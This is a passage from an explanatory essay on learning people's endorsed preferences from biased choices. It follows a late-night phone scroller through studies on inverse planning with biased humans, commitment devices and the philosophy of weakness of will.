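| Between 0.25 and 1 | 0.5 to 2 | Support sleep on 5 nights in 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
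| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Support sleep on half of all nights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1 (no bias) | 0.5 | Support scrolling | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | Support sleep | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing the assumption from the first row to the second, and then to either exact value, reduces the calculated loss to zero. Both exact values therefore look equally safe, although one serves the person and the other never does. Lazzati and Metelli describe a trade-off: a stricter assumption reduces the error the designer can measure but increases the misspecification error, which is hidden from the designer. They consider a strict assumption acceptable if it seems realistic enough. If no realistic assumption makes the calculated loss tolerable, they conclude that the data cannot support the task.

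They would rather collect more data than tighten the assumption, and they propose an adaptive rule for choosing which data to collect. The learner picks the source of feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in worst-case loss, whatever the feedback turns out to be. For the scroller, the learner would favour questions about next week, since further questions about tonight cannot reduce the loss. However, the rule relies on an assumed relationship between each kind of feedback and the reward.

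Suppose the designer starts from the second row, with b between 0.5 and 1, and the assistant learns exactly how the person answers questions about next week. The calculated loss falls from 0.5 to zero in either case. The actual loss falls by the same amount if the person has present bias, but rises from 0.5 to 1 if they really prefer scrolling and like to sound sensible about next week.

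## Experiments on learning the bias together with the reward

The recovery proofs require designers to specify the form of a person's bias before collecting any answers. Researchers have also tried to estimate the bias from behaviour, usually as a few unknown numbers in a formula and in one case as a neural network. Most of their experiments use simulated people, whose true rewards the experimenters chose and therefore know.

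### A café, a doughnut shop and a detour

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, begin with a person who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit, much like the scroller. Their learner allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, either naive or sophisticated. It starts with uniform priors over bounded ranges and jointly infers what the person wants, what they believe, how steeply they discount and how noisy their choices are. The person chooses among places to eat, each with one value on arrival and another a step later, so a place can become tempting as the person gets close.

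In one simulated neighbourhood, a walker takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A walker with consistent preferences would have either gone to another doughnut branch nearer the start or kept walking to the café. The learner infers either that the walker's choices are very noisy or that the walker is naive and values the café only a little more than doughnuts, since a much stronger preference would have been enough to resist the doughnuts. A second walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. This fits a sophisticated planner, but also someone who was heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed.

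Evans and colleagues then compared their learner with people. In three episodes, a walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after the detour. A learner that makes no allowance for time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their learner, which does allow for it, gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of 50 people chose the café. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure, but with 50 people it should be about 14, which makes the result compatible with an even split. The result does suggest that many people consider more than how often the walker ate at each place.

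Other groups judged why the walkers behaved as they did. The 120 people who had first seen two trips suggesting that the walker liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People without that background more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. The learner's three leading explanations matched the ones given by people without the background.

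These experiments test whether the learner reasons about the walker as people do, not whether the learner or the people are right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for future work.

If this kind of learner asked the scroller only about tonight, it would stay uncertain whether sleep ranks first, and its priors would determine how uncertain. As before, *w* is the weight on tomorrow's benefit and *b* is the factor by which present bias shrinks delayed rewards. From the answers, the learner can infer only that *b* × *w* = 0.5, so sleep ranks first if *b* is below 2/3. With uniform priors on *b* between 0 and 1 and *w* between 0 and 2, the learner ends up 71% sure that sleep ranks first. If the prior on *b* runs from 0.5 to 1 instead, it ends up 42% sure. Further questions about tonight would not change either figure.

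### A neural network in place of a formula

Naming particular biases in advance is risky because the person may have a different one. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because they expected the work to take only two weeks. A learner that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, which predicts what the person will do from a map and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward fits every policy if the planner can be anything, so the method needs some assumptions.

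The first assumption is that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. It does not exclude the reversed planner and reward described earlier, because that pair predicts the same behaviour on every map. Shah and colleagues consider two ways to exclude it:

- The person is close to optimal. A planner that always does worst by its own reward is as far from optimal as possible, so a learner that stays near optimal planning will not adopt it.
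- The learner knows the person's reward on some tasks. If it knows that someone wanted to reach a certain square and sees them walk there, it can reject the reversed planner, which predicts that they would have stayed away. Since people plan in the same way throughout, the learner can also reject that planner on tasks where the reward is unknown.

Each addition leads to an algorithm, and both receive 8,000 demonstrations. With known rewards, the learner trains the network on 7,000 of the demonstrations, then freezes it and adjusts the rewards for the other 1,000 until the network reproduces what the person did. With near-optimality, the learner first trains the network on 7,000 simulated tasks that a perfect planner has solved. It uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

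The demonstrators moved around a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarding or penalising squares. There were six types of demonstrator: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, and either overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version. The table gives the share of the available reward that an assistant would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, averaged separately over the six original demonstrators and their six noisy versions.

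| Learner | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal people | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning formula that assumes optimal people | 96% | 48% |

The two learners that estimated the planner did well with both groups, while each fixed assumption failed badly with at least one. But for demonstrators without noise, estimating the planner did no better than assuming optimality with the same network, and the exact formula did nine points better. With a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the exact formula recovered 98% of the reward and the adaptive networks about 87%. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the losses from the network's approximate planning outweighed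 the benefit of learning the bias. This does not hold for noisy demonstrators, where the exact formula fell far behind because it made the wrong assumption. The losses also reflect the network they used in 2019, and they expected better networks to reduce the gap.

Without the near-optimal start, joint training recovered only 2.6% of the reward. Yet this version was better at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions when the walls moved, getting 72% right compared with 64% for the version that had the start.

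Assuming near-optimal planning fails for the scroller. Every pair with *bw* = 0.5 fits the answers about tonight, and the one closest to optimal planning has *b* = 1 and *w* = 0.5. A learner that started from an unbiased planner would infer *w* = 0.5 and have no reason to revise it, because it already fitted every answer. The assumption would then exclude the endorsed reward as well as the reversed one. Shah and colleagues studied easier cases than the scroller, who usually ends the night on the phone. They suspect that assuming optimality often worked because most of their demonstrators eventually reached the best square, which an assistant could then head for.

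Shah and colleagues recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about bias. Later researchers have mostly studied particular biases or simple corrections. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, combines models of planning with models of attention.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies how much a learner could gain from a perfect model of someone's bias. It uses the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, assuming the best action. Changing one part of the equation produces one kind of bias. For instance, a lower discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and distorted probabilities make them optimistic or pessimistic.

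They simulated each bias at several strengths in 20 random environments, with 64 possible rewards in each. When the learner knew the bias exactly and had enough observations, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one strength at which behaviour was more informative about the reward than rational behaviour. They had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative.

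A driving simulation shows how this can happen. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in the weight they gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap whatever the reward, so watching the manoeuvre removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver removed about half of the uncertainty.

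Random errors can help for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better option reveals which one is better, but not by how much. If they sometimes make mistakes, the frequency of the mistakes shows how close the options are.

A known bias does not always help the learner. If the learner knew that the scroller had *b* = 0.5, it could work out *w* from answers about tonight, but would need four times as many answers as for an unbiased person with the same endorsed reward. This is because the bias halves the effect of *w* on the choice, and the number of answers needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the square of that effect.

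Using the wrong model was far more harmful. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its final belief could be worse than its prior. The scroller's learner started with 50% probability on the endorsed weight and had about 1% after ten typical answers.

Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. For the scroller, a learner that assumes any *b* below 2/3 ranks sleep first, although assuming 0.25 gives *w* = 2, twice the endorsed weight. But the learner has to be right that there is a bias. If a person with no present bias really endorses *w* = 0.5, a learner that assumes *b* = 0.5 infers *w* = 1, and the assistant keeps telling them to go to bed.

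None of these experiments involved real people. Chan and colleagues explain that this would be difficult because experimenters would have to find out what participants really wanted. If the experimenters misunderstood how bias affected the participants' reports, they could not detect the mistake from the experiment.

### A reliability estimate for each kind of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler correction. They kept the Boltzmann-rational model but fitted β separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes, and stopping a robot partway. To fit β, they asked the person to pursue a known reward, such as points for squares of certain colours, and observed how well the person did.

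The simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then five on an unknown one. When they were short-sighted, or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, fitting β to their demonstrations worked better than assuming β = 1. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. In one test, the simulated people were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments. On a scale where 0 matches planning for the true reward and 1 matches acting at random, regret fell from 0.37 with β = 1 to 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.05 when the learner knew the biases exactly.

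Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then gave too much weight to mistaken choices. Even with a fitted β, the learner often performed much worse than one that knew the bias.

The fitted values also affect which feedback an adaptive learner asks for. Demonstrations reveal more when people are reliable, because a demonstration is a choice of one route from a very large number. Comparisons can reveal more when people make many errors, because someone acting almost at random will usually demonstrate a route that reveals little, while the learner can pick two options whose comparison would be informative. A learner with the wrong β may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

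Ghosal and colleagues also tested this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. For each reward, the learner fitted β using that person's feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people already answered almost optimally. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. However, the sample was small, and people's main difficulty was with the controls. The experimenters also chose the rewards, so the study did not test what happens when people act against their own goals.

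Suppose the scroller's assistant treats questions about tonight and questions about next week as two kinds of feedback, and knows during calibration that *w* = 1. For next week, the best-fitting β is 0.5. For tonight, the person usually picks the less endorsed option, so the best β the model allows is 0, at which those answers carry no information. An adaptive learner that used these values to learn *w* from scratch would ask only about next week and reach the correct value of 1.

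This works only because the designer supplied the endorsed weight for the calibration. Giving the scroller a pretend goal instead might produce misleading values. Someone who earns points in a game for choosing sleep will probably choose it consistently, since the game's imaginary videos are not tempting. The assistant would then set a high β and treat the person's real choices at 11 p.m. as reliable evidence that they wanted to scroll. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a reward for calibration may be difficult outside the laboratory.

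### Distrusting particular answers

Lowering β for every answer cannot change which of two options the learner ranks first. Lowering it only for suspicious answers can, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used this to train language models. A second language model judges how likely it is that the response a person preferred reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets β for that one comparison:

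β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, between 0 and 1. The threshold θ determines how suspicious a preference must be before it loses much of its weight, and k determines how sharply the weight falls.

For example, suppose three people prefer a biased response and one prefers the correct response. With the same β for everyone, the learned reward favors the biased response. If the judge's estimates give β = 0.1 for each biased preference and 0.9 for the correct one, the initial pull on the learned reward is 0.3 towards the biased response and 0.9 towards the correct one.

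Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They simulated human preferences in which the biased response won three times out of four. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. Training with any fixed β reduced the rate of correct answers to roughly 2%.

The result depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The method did at least 80 percentage points better than training with a fixed β on the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but the two differed by at most one point on the four where the judge was little better than guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong and reversed its verdicts there, and they chose θ and k on examples with known correct answers.

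It is reasonable to assume known answers for the puzzles in these tests. One describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. By the rules of probability, the second cannot be more likely, whatever anyone prefers. No such rule determines when the scroller should go to bed. If the judge distrusted every choice of scrolling, with the same values of 0.1 and 0.9, the pull would be 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.07 towards scrolling and 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.24 towards sleep. The learner would rank sleep first, and would do the same for a person who gave identical answers but was content to scroll. The judge's view of late-night scrolling would therefore determine the ranking for both people.

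Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This defence is more convincing for errors of logic than for present bias. Experiments can show that a person's choices change with timing, but not which choice the person endorses.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

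People can also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about what will happen. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, a randomised trial with 211 people, almost all from one university. Participants helped an elf plan a route past holes to a cookie. Some read that the ground was stable, while others read that it was slippery and that the elf might fall into a hole from a tile next to it. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan.

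Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip. They then gave feedback by choosing between routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to interrupt one. The instructions shifted their feedback by about one standard deviation in total. Changes in the slip ratings accounted for 0.59 of a standard deviation when the landscape looked grassy and 0.33 when it looked icy. The rest may reflect beliefs that the ratings didn't measure, or participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted.

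A learner that assumed everyone knew the true conditions could mistake a fear of slipping for a liking for long walks. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues' learner gained by switching to the kind of feedback that people gave more reliably, but switching would not help if the same false belief influenced all three kinds. Shaheen and colleagues propose no remedy of their own, but they describe an earlier method by Gong and Zhang that estimates a person's beliefs and reward together.

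False beliefs and akrasia can produce the same choices. A learner that allowed only for false beliefs could explain the scroller's answers about tonight by assuming that they expect sleep to bring a benefit of 2 instead of 4. It would infer the correct weight, *w* = 1, but might try to help by explaining how much better they would feel after a good night's sleep. The scroller already knows this, so the explanation would not change their choices. Questions about next week would reveal the error, because someone with that false belief would still choose scrolling 73% of the time, while the scroller does so 38% of the time. The assistant could also explain the benefit once and see whether the person's choices changed.

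### Borrowing an estimate of the bias

Shah and colleagues use tasks with known rewards, and Ghosal and colleagues use a calibration step, to measure a person's errors in one set of choices and then interpret another set. Both methods assume that the person makes similar errors in the two sets. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different mental shortcuts, and so have different biases, in different kinds of task.

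Suppose the assistant knows what the scroller endorses about saving money, and estimates *b* = 0.9 from their saving because they save almost as much as they plan to. Using 0.9 to interpret the choices about tonight gives *w* = 0.56, which ranks scrolling first. The estimate from money would have to be below 2/3 to give the right ranking. The link between steep discounting of money and addiction suggests that measuring bias in one domain may help estimate it in another. But a correlation across many people does not guarantee that one person has the same bias with money as with a phone.

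Horter and colleagues report a small success at transferring a correction for anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting number influences a judgement. After they trained their model with the adjusted β on a set of questions that included anchoring, its accuracy on anchoring questions from a different set rose from 37.7% to 44.3%.

The assistant might instead combine data from many people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward but look different distances ahead, and a learner that knows neither the reward nor the discount factors. Questions about tonight would not identify the reward even if people shared it. If a hundred scrollers all endorsed the same *w*, each would still have their own unknown *b*, and the assistant could learn only the hundred products *bw* from their answers.

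An estimate can also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on learning people's biases, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that the way a person acts stays fixed. Suppose the assistant correctly measures *b* = 0.8 during a good month, when the person chooses scrolling on 45% of nights. Then a stressful period lowers *b* to 0.5, and the person is again scrolling on 73% of nights. The assistant still uses *b* = 0.8, so as new answers replace the old ones, its estimate of *w* falls from 1 to about 0.63. It concludes that the person no longer cares enough about sleep, and it starts supporting the scrolling during the relapse.

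## Arguments about which choices reveal the endorsed preference

Two designers could study the same record of the scroller's answers, agree on the probability of each answer, and still disagree about whether the assistant should support sleep. One believes the scroller endorses sleep but gives in at night, while the other believes the scroller endorses scrolling, acts on that preference at eleven, and answers questions about next week the way they think they ought to.

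Suppose a question asks a person to choose between a pleasure x and a later benefit y. As before, β = 1, so the log-odds of choosing the pleasure equal the value the person gives it when answering minus the value they give the later benefit.

| | Present-biased scroller | Contented scroller |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed reward | Pleasure plus benefit | Pleasure plus half the benefit |
| Log-odds tonight | x − 0.5y, because they halve the benefit | x − 0.5y, because that is what they endorse |
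| Log-odds for next week | 0.5x − 0.5y, because they halve both | 0.5x − 0.5y, because they play down the pleasure by half |
| What would serve them (x = 3, y = 4) | Sleep, by 4 to 3 | Scrolling, by 3 to 2 |

The contented scroller plays down the pleasure because planning an evening of videos a week ahead sounds frivolous. Both people scroll on 73% of nights and pick scrolling for next week 38% of the time. We cannot tell them apart by changing the stakes, because the formulas match for every x and y.

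Supporting the wrong option makes either person one unit worse off each night. The two accounts predict the same answers to these questions, so no number of them will change which account a designer believes.

Economists have the same dispute about people whose choices change with time, which Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Some trust the earlier choice because distance from the reward keeps self-control from lapsing. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualise it too much from afar. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle the dispute, so a normative assumption is needed.

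### Choices made in advance

The simplest assumption is that the week-ahead answers count and the answers at eleven do not. To state such an assumption precisely, Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice situation by the options available and an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect the choice but that an adviser should ignore when judging what is good for the person. Examples include the time of the choice, the default option, and an irrelevant number someone has just mentioned. The *welfare-relevant domain* is the set of choice situations that the adviser takes as guidance. Within it, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available.

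Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, so an adviser can always use it to rank a finite set of options at least partly. They also prove that any criterion that draws more distinctions must overrule some choice in the domain.

If the domain includes both timings, the scroller does not unambiguously choose either sleep or scrolling over the other. The criterion can still rule out other options. Suppose the scroller could also sit through advertisements until one in the morning, with pleasure 1 and benefit 0. They value this below both sleep and scrolling, tonight and a week ahead, so the assistant should never steer them towards it. Even this conclusion requires the designer to set aside random errors first. A Boltzmann-rational person picks every option occasionally, so a criterion that excludes only options never chosen over the alternatives would exclude nothing.

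Treating "sleep chosen tonight" and "sleep chosen a week ahead" as different options would remove the conflict between the person's choices, but those choices could then no longer guide an adviser. Bernheim and Rangel point out that an adviser who decides on the person's behalf would face new options, such as "sleep chosen by the adviser", which the person has never chosen between.

To reach a verdict on sleep, the designer has to exclude some choices from the domain and justify excluding them. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude a choice on the grounds that the person misunderstood their options, and they would use evidence other than the choices themselves to show this. For example, American visitors to Britain often step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would infer from this that they want to be hit. Bernheim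 and Rangel argue similarly about addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use causes one of the brain's systems for forecasting rewards to malfunction near cues associated with the drug. They would disregard choices made near those cues and follow choices made elsewhere, such as commitments made in advance.

This is a good defence of advance choices when the evidence exists. For the scroller, the assistant could ask at eleven at night how tired they expect to be the next day, then compare the answer with how tired they actually are. But the example assumes that the scroller already knows how they will feel, so they would predict correctly, and the test would give the designer no reason to discard the choices made at night.

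The designer could also count choices, since people usually follow the rule and only sometimes the exception. However, the result depends on what is counted. The scroller prefers sleep when they consider next Tuesday from any earlier day and prefers scrolling only when Tuesday night arrives, so sleep comes out ahead if the designer counts viewpoints. But they face the choice at eleven every night and consider next Tuesday only when the assistant asks, so scrolling comes out ahead if the designer counts actual occasions. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may decide best in a situation that is rare.

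They also give a formal argument for advance choices that applies to plans covering many periods. Suppose the designer keeps only choices that settle a whole plan at once, because each expresses a single coherent view, and drops plans that people make bit by bit. For a person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting who divides a budget over time, the best plan is then exactly the one they would choose at the start, because nobody can choose what they have already consumed. Someone's choices in June, for example, cannot reveal what they then think of their spending in March. The missing evidence about later views explains why the earliest view prevails, but it is a poor reason to think that view wiser.

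The assistant could instead ask the scroller at noon whether to follow the choices they make at eleven or the ones they make a week ahead. Bernheim and Rangel object that a person has to make any such choice before the reward arrives. The noon answer is therefore an advance choice, so it is not neutral evidence about whether advance choices deserve more weight. Asking the scroller whether to follow their noon answer or their evening answer would raise the same problem.

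### Paying to remove an option

People sometimes give up money or freedom to stop themselves from doing something later. This seems to be stronger evidence of the preference they endorse than an answer about next week, because it suggests that they expect their preference to reverse and want to prevent that.

Gul and Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control*, analyse such behaviour by asking how a person ranks *menus*, the sets of options from which they will choose later. In standard economic theory, an extra option never makes a menu worse, since the person can ignore it. A person has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer a smaller menu to one that contains it. Gul and Pesendorfer explain this with two scores for each option: u, its value if the person could commit to it, and v, how tempting it is at the moment of choice. The person later chooses the option with the highest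 u + v, and

value of a menu = u(chosen option) − [v(most tempting option) − v(chosen option)]

The part in brackets is the cost of self-control, which is zero if the person gives in.

If sleep has u = 4 and v = 0, and scrolling has u = 3 and v = 2, the person scrolls at night because u + v is 5 for scrolling and 4 for sleep. A menu with both options is worth 3, while a menu with only sleep is worth 4, so the person would give up as much as one unit to have the phone locked. If scrolling has a temptation score of only 0.5, the person chooses sleep, but having to resist lowers the value of the menu with both options to 3.5. They would still give up as much as half a unit for the lock. In this model, a person can want commitment even if they would not have given in without it.

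The model relies on the *set betweenness* axiom, under which combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that this rules out plausible forms of temptation. For instance, someone may crave either videos or games late at night without knowing in advance which. Having both on the phone could then be worse than having either one alone, which the axiom forbids. A learner built on the axiom could misinterpret such a person's demand for locks.

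A more basic difficulty is that u comes from what the person would commit to beforehand. Calling u the endorsed reward therefore repeats the assumption that advance choices reveal the endorsed preference, though we also learn that the person will pay for what they choose in advance.

Requiring people to pay for the lock does make the contented scroller less plausible. At six in the evening, a present-biased scroller who foresaw the night would give up about 0.37 units for the lock. The contented scroller would offer the same if they assessed the lock as they answer questions about next week, counting only half the pleasure of scrolling. But by their own endorsed reward, they would also lose 0.73 units of enjoyment a night, because the lock takes away one unit on the 73% of nights when they would have scrolled. In total, they would be giving up about 1.1 units a night to seem sensible to others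 or to themselves. Some people might do that, but fewer than would give a respectable answer for free.

Before relying on payment, a designer needs to know whether the people who accept commitments are those who foresee their lapses. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between receiving $80 unconditionally and receiving $80 only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times over the next four weeks. Someone who doesn't want to influence their own behaviour has nothing to gain from the condition, yet 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

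The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only if the person visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted it. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold, and people who accepted one were more likely to accept the other. No consistent plan for self-control explains wanting both. Participants could tell the two contracts apart, since those who expected to go often thought they were likely to meet the first and unlikely to meet the second. Carrera and colleagues attribute the pattern to people misjudging what a contract is worth, or feeling that they are supposed to say yes.

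The researchers compared acceptance of the contracts with a finer measure of self-awareness. A person who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that, they must also value the extra visits the bonus would lead them to make. On average, participants valued raising their own future attendance at between $1.78 and $3.00 a visit, so many foresaw a problem. But people who scored higher on this measure were barely more likely to accept the contracts.

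Telling people about their weakness even reduced acceptance of the contracts for more visits. Some participants saw a record of their past visits and were told, truthfully, that members tend to overestimate how often they will come. This roughly tripled the measure of self-awareness and lowered acceptance by 8 percentage points. People who know they may fail have good reason to refuse. Of those who wanted and received the contract for 12 visits, 35% missed the target and lost the $80. Similarly, *When Commitment Fails* reports that 55% of low-income customers defaulted and lost money on savings accounts for which they had chosen both the savings plan and the penalty for breaking it.

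The gym study does not show that every commitment is poor evidence of what people endorse. Just over half of those who accepted a contract for more visits refused one for fewer visits, and Carrera and colleagues caution that other contracts and other kinds of behaviour may differ. But even accepting only the contract for more visits was not positively related to self-awareness. An assistant that offers the scroller a lock could at least run a similar check by also offering a small payment for staying up past midnight. If the scroller accepts both offers, neither choice is much evidence of what they endorse.

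### Wanting to want something else

Timing may be the wrong criterion, because a person can be in conflict with a desire even while acting on it. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses this conflict to explain which desires are truly a person's own. He calls the desire that moves someone to act their *will*. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

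Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to their cravings. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire prevails. The first addict can truthfully say that the craving moves them against their will, because they have identified with the desire to abstain. A learner that saw only how often each addict took the drug could not tell the two apart, but Frankfurt describes the first addict as trying everything to stop, and those attempts might show up in other choices.

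This account suits the scroller and gives the assistant something specific to ask about. The assistant should ask which desire the person wants to act on, not merely which desires they would like to have, because someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug in order to understand them, but has no wish to take it. Similarly, someone might want to feel sleepy at eleven out of curiosity about what being a morning person is like.

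Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding one to the conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". A person may be as indifferent to their higher-order desires as the wanton is to ordinary ones, and the same problem recurs at the third or fourth order. Frankfurt anticipated this and replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson answers that this either ends the series arbitrarily or relies on the decisive commitment itself, in which case the higher order adds nothing.

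Watson seems right that a second-order volition does not by itself show what a person endorses. Frankfurt concedes that people may form these volitions capriciously, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. The contented scroller could have such a volition, wishing to be moved by the thought of an early night because their parents admired early risers, and still, on reflection, prefer their evenings as they are.

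In Watson's view, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them to act. Their wishes about their desires follow from the answer. He therefore distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would say make up a good and defensible life, when they are calm and not deceiving themselves.

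Watson also describes two ways in which people can mistake their own values, which cover both readings of the scroller. A strong desire can sway a person's judgement while it lasts, so that scrolling seems worthwhile only at eleven. Upbringing can also leave someone with an aversion that they express in the language of values and feel guilty about defying, although they see no justification for it. His example is a person who was taught that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it after finding no reason to stay married. He admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting by behaviour, since valuing something partly means being disposed to pursue it.

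### Judging one thing best and doing another

A considered judgement takes all the person's reasons into account, including the pleasure of scrolling. This is its main advantage over a bare desire of any order. If the scroller has already weighed the pleasure and concluded that sleep is better, treating their choice to scroll at night as a further reason to favour scrolling would count the pleasure twice.

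Donald Davidson explained how someone can act against such a judgement in his 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* He held that people who act intentionally do what they most want among the things they think they can do, and that they most want what they judge to be better. Together these claims seem to make akrasia impossible. Davidson resolved this by separating two kinds of judgement. "All things considered, sleep is better" is conditional on the person's reasons, while "scrolling is better" is unconditional and accompanies the action. The conditional judgement does not logically imply that sleep is better unconditionally, so the scroller can hold both judgements without contradiction. They are still irrational, because they fail to act on the judgement that rests on all their reasons.

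On this account, an action reveals only the unconditional judgement. A learner that wants the other one has to find it elsewhere.

Davidson also warned against assuming that considered judgement always favours the respectable option. In one of his examples, a man relaxing in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, he should stay in bed, because missing one night will do little harm and getting up would spoil his rest. But his feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong, and he gets up. This is akrasia, because he acts against his own judgement. The contented scroller's answers about next week could also come from a feeling of what one ought to do rather than from considered judgement.

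Considered judgements can be wrong too. Nomy Arpaly's work on *inverse akrasia*, including her book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), concerns people who act against their judgement and do better for it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he cannot do it and thinks himself weak. Arpaly argues that he deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though his official morality does not recognise it. In another example, about a person's own interests, Emily firmly believes that she should complete a doctorate in chemistry, but she is restless and unhappy for reasons that make the programme wrong for her. She quits on impulse and calls herself lazy, although leaving makes more sense than her judgement did.

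Suppose the scroller works long shifts and spends the late evening exchanging videos with a sister abroad, who is free only then. The scroller believes that responsible adults are in bed by eleven and has never considered how much this contact matters to them. An assistant that enforced that belief would cut them off from someone they love.

A defender of considered judgement can reply that the endorsed reward depends on what the person wants *on reflection*, and that this person has not reflected enough. Emily and the scroller might both change their minds if someone described their situations to them. The reply is fair, but it means the learner has to predict the judgement a person would make under better conditions, rather than use one they have already made. To do that, the learner needs a model of how reflection would change the person's mind.

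Arpaly's cases suggest useful questions, such as whether the scroller still stays up late when their sister is travelling. If they put the phone down early, they are responding to a reason when they stay up late. If they stay up just as long, ordinary akrasia becomes more likely. Someone still has to judge which reasons are good, since staying up for better videos is also a response to a reason.

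### Asking people what they endorse

The assistant could ask outright, "On reflection, which do you want me to support, sleep or scrolling?" As with any other query, it would have to assume how probable each reply is given each possible endorsed reward.

Suppose the designer assumes that people who endorse sleep say "sleep" 95% of the time and that people who endorse scrolling say it 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, one reply of "sleep" gives odds of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75 to 1, in favour of present bias. The endorsement question has an expected information gain of 0.33 nats. Questions about tonight and next week have none, so a learner that selects questions by expected gain would ask only about endorsement.

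Now suppose that the person endorses scrolling but, being anxious to sound sensible, says "sleep" 80% of the time. Each reply adds on average

0.8 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.2 × ln(0.05/0.80) = 0.69 nats

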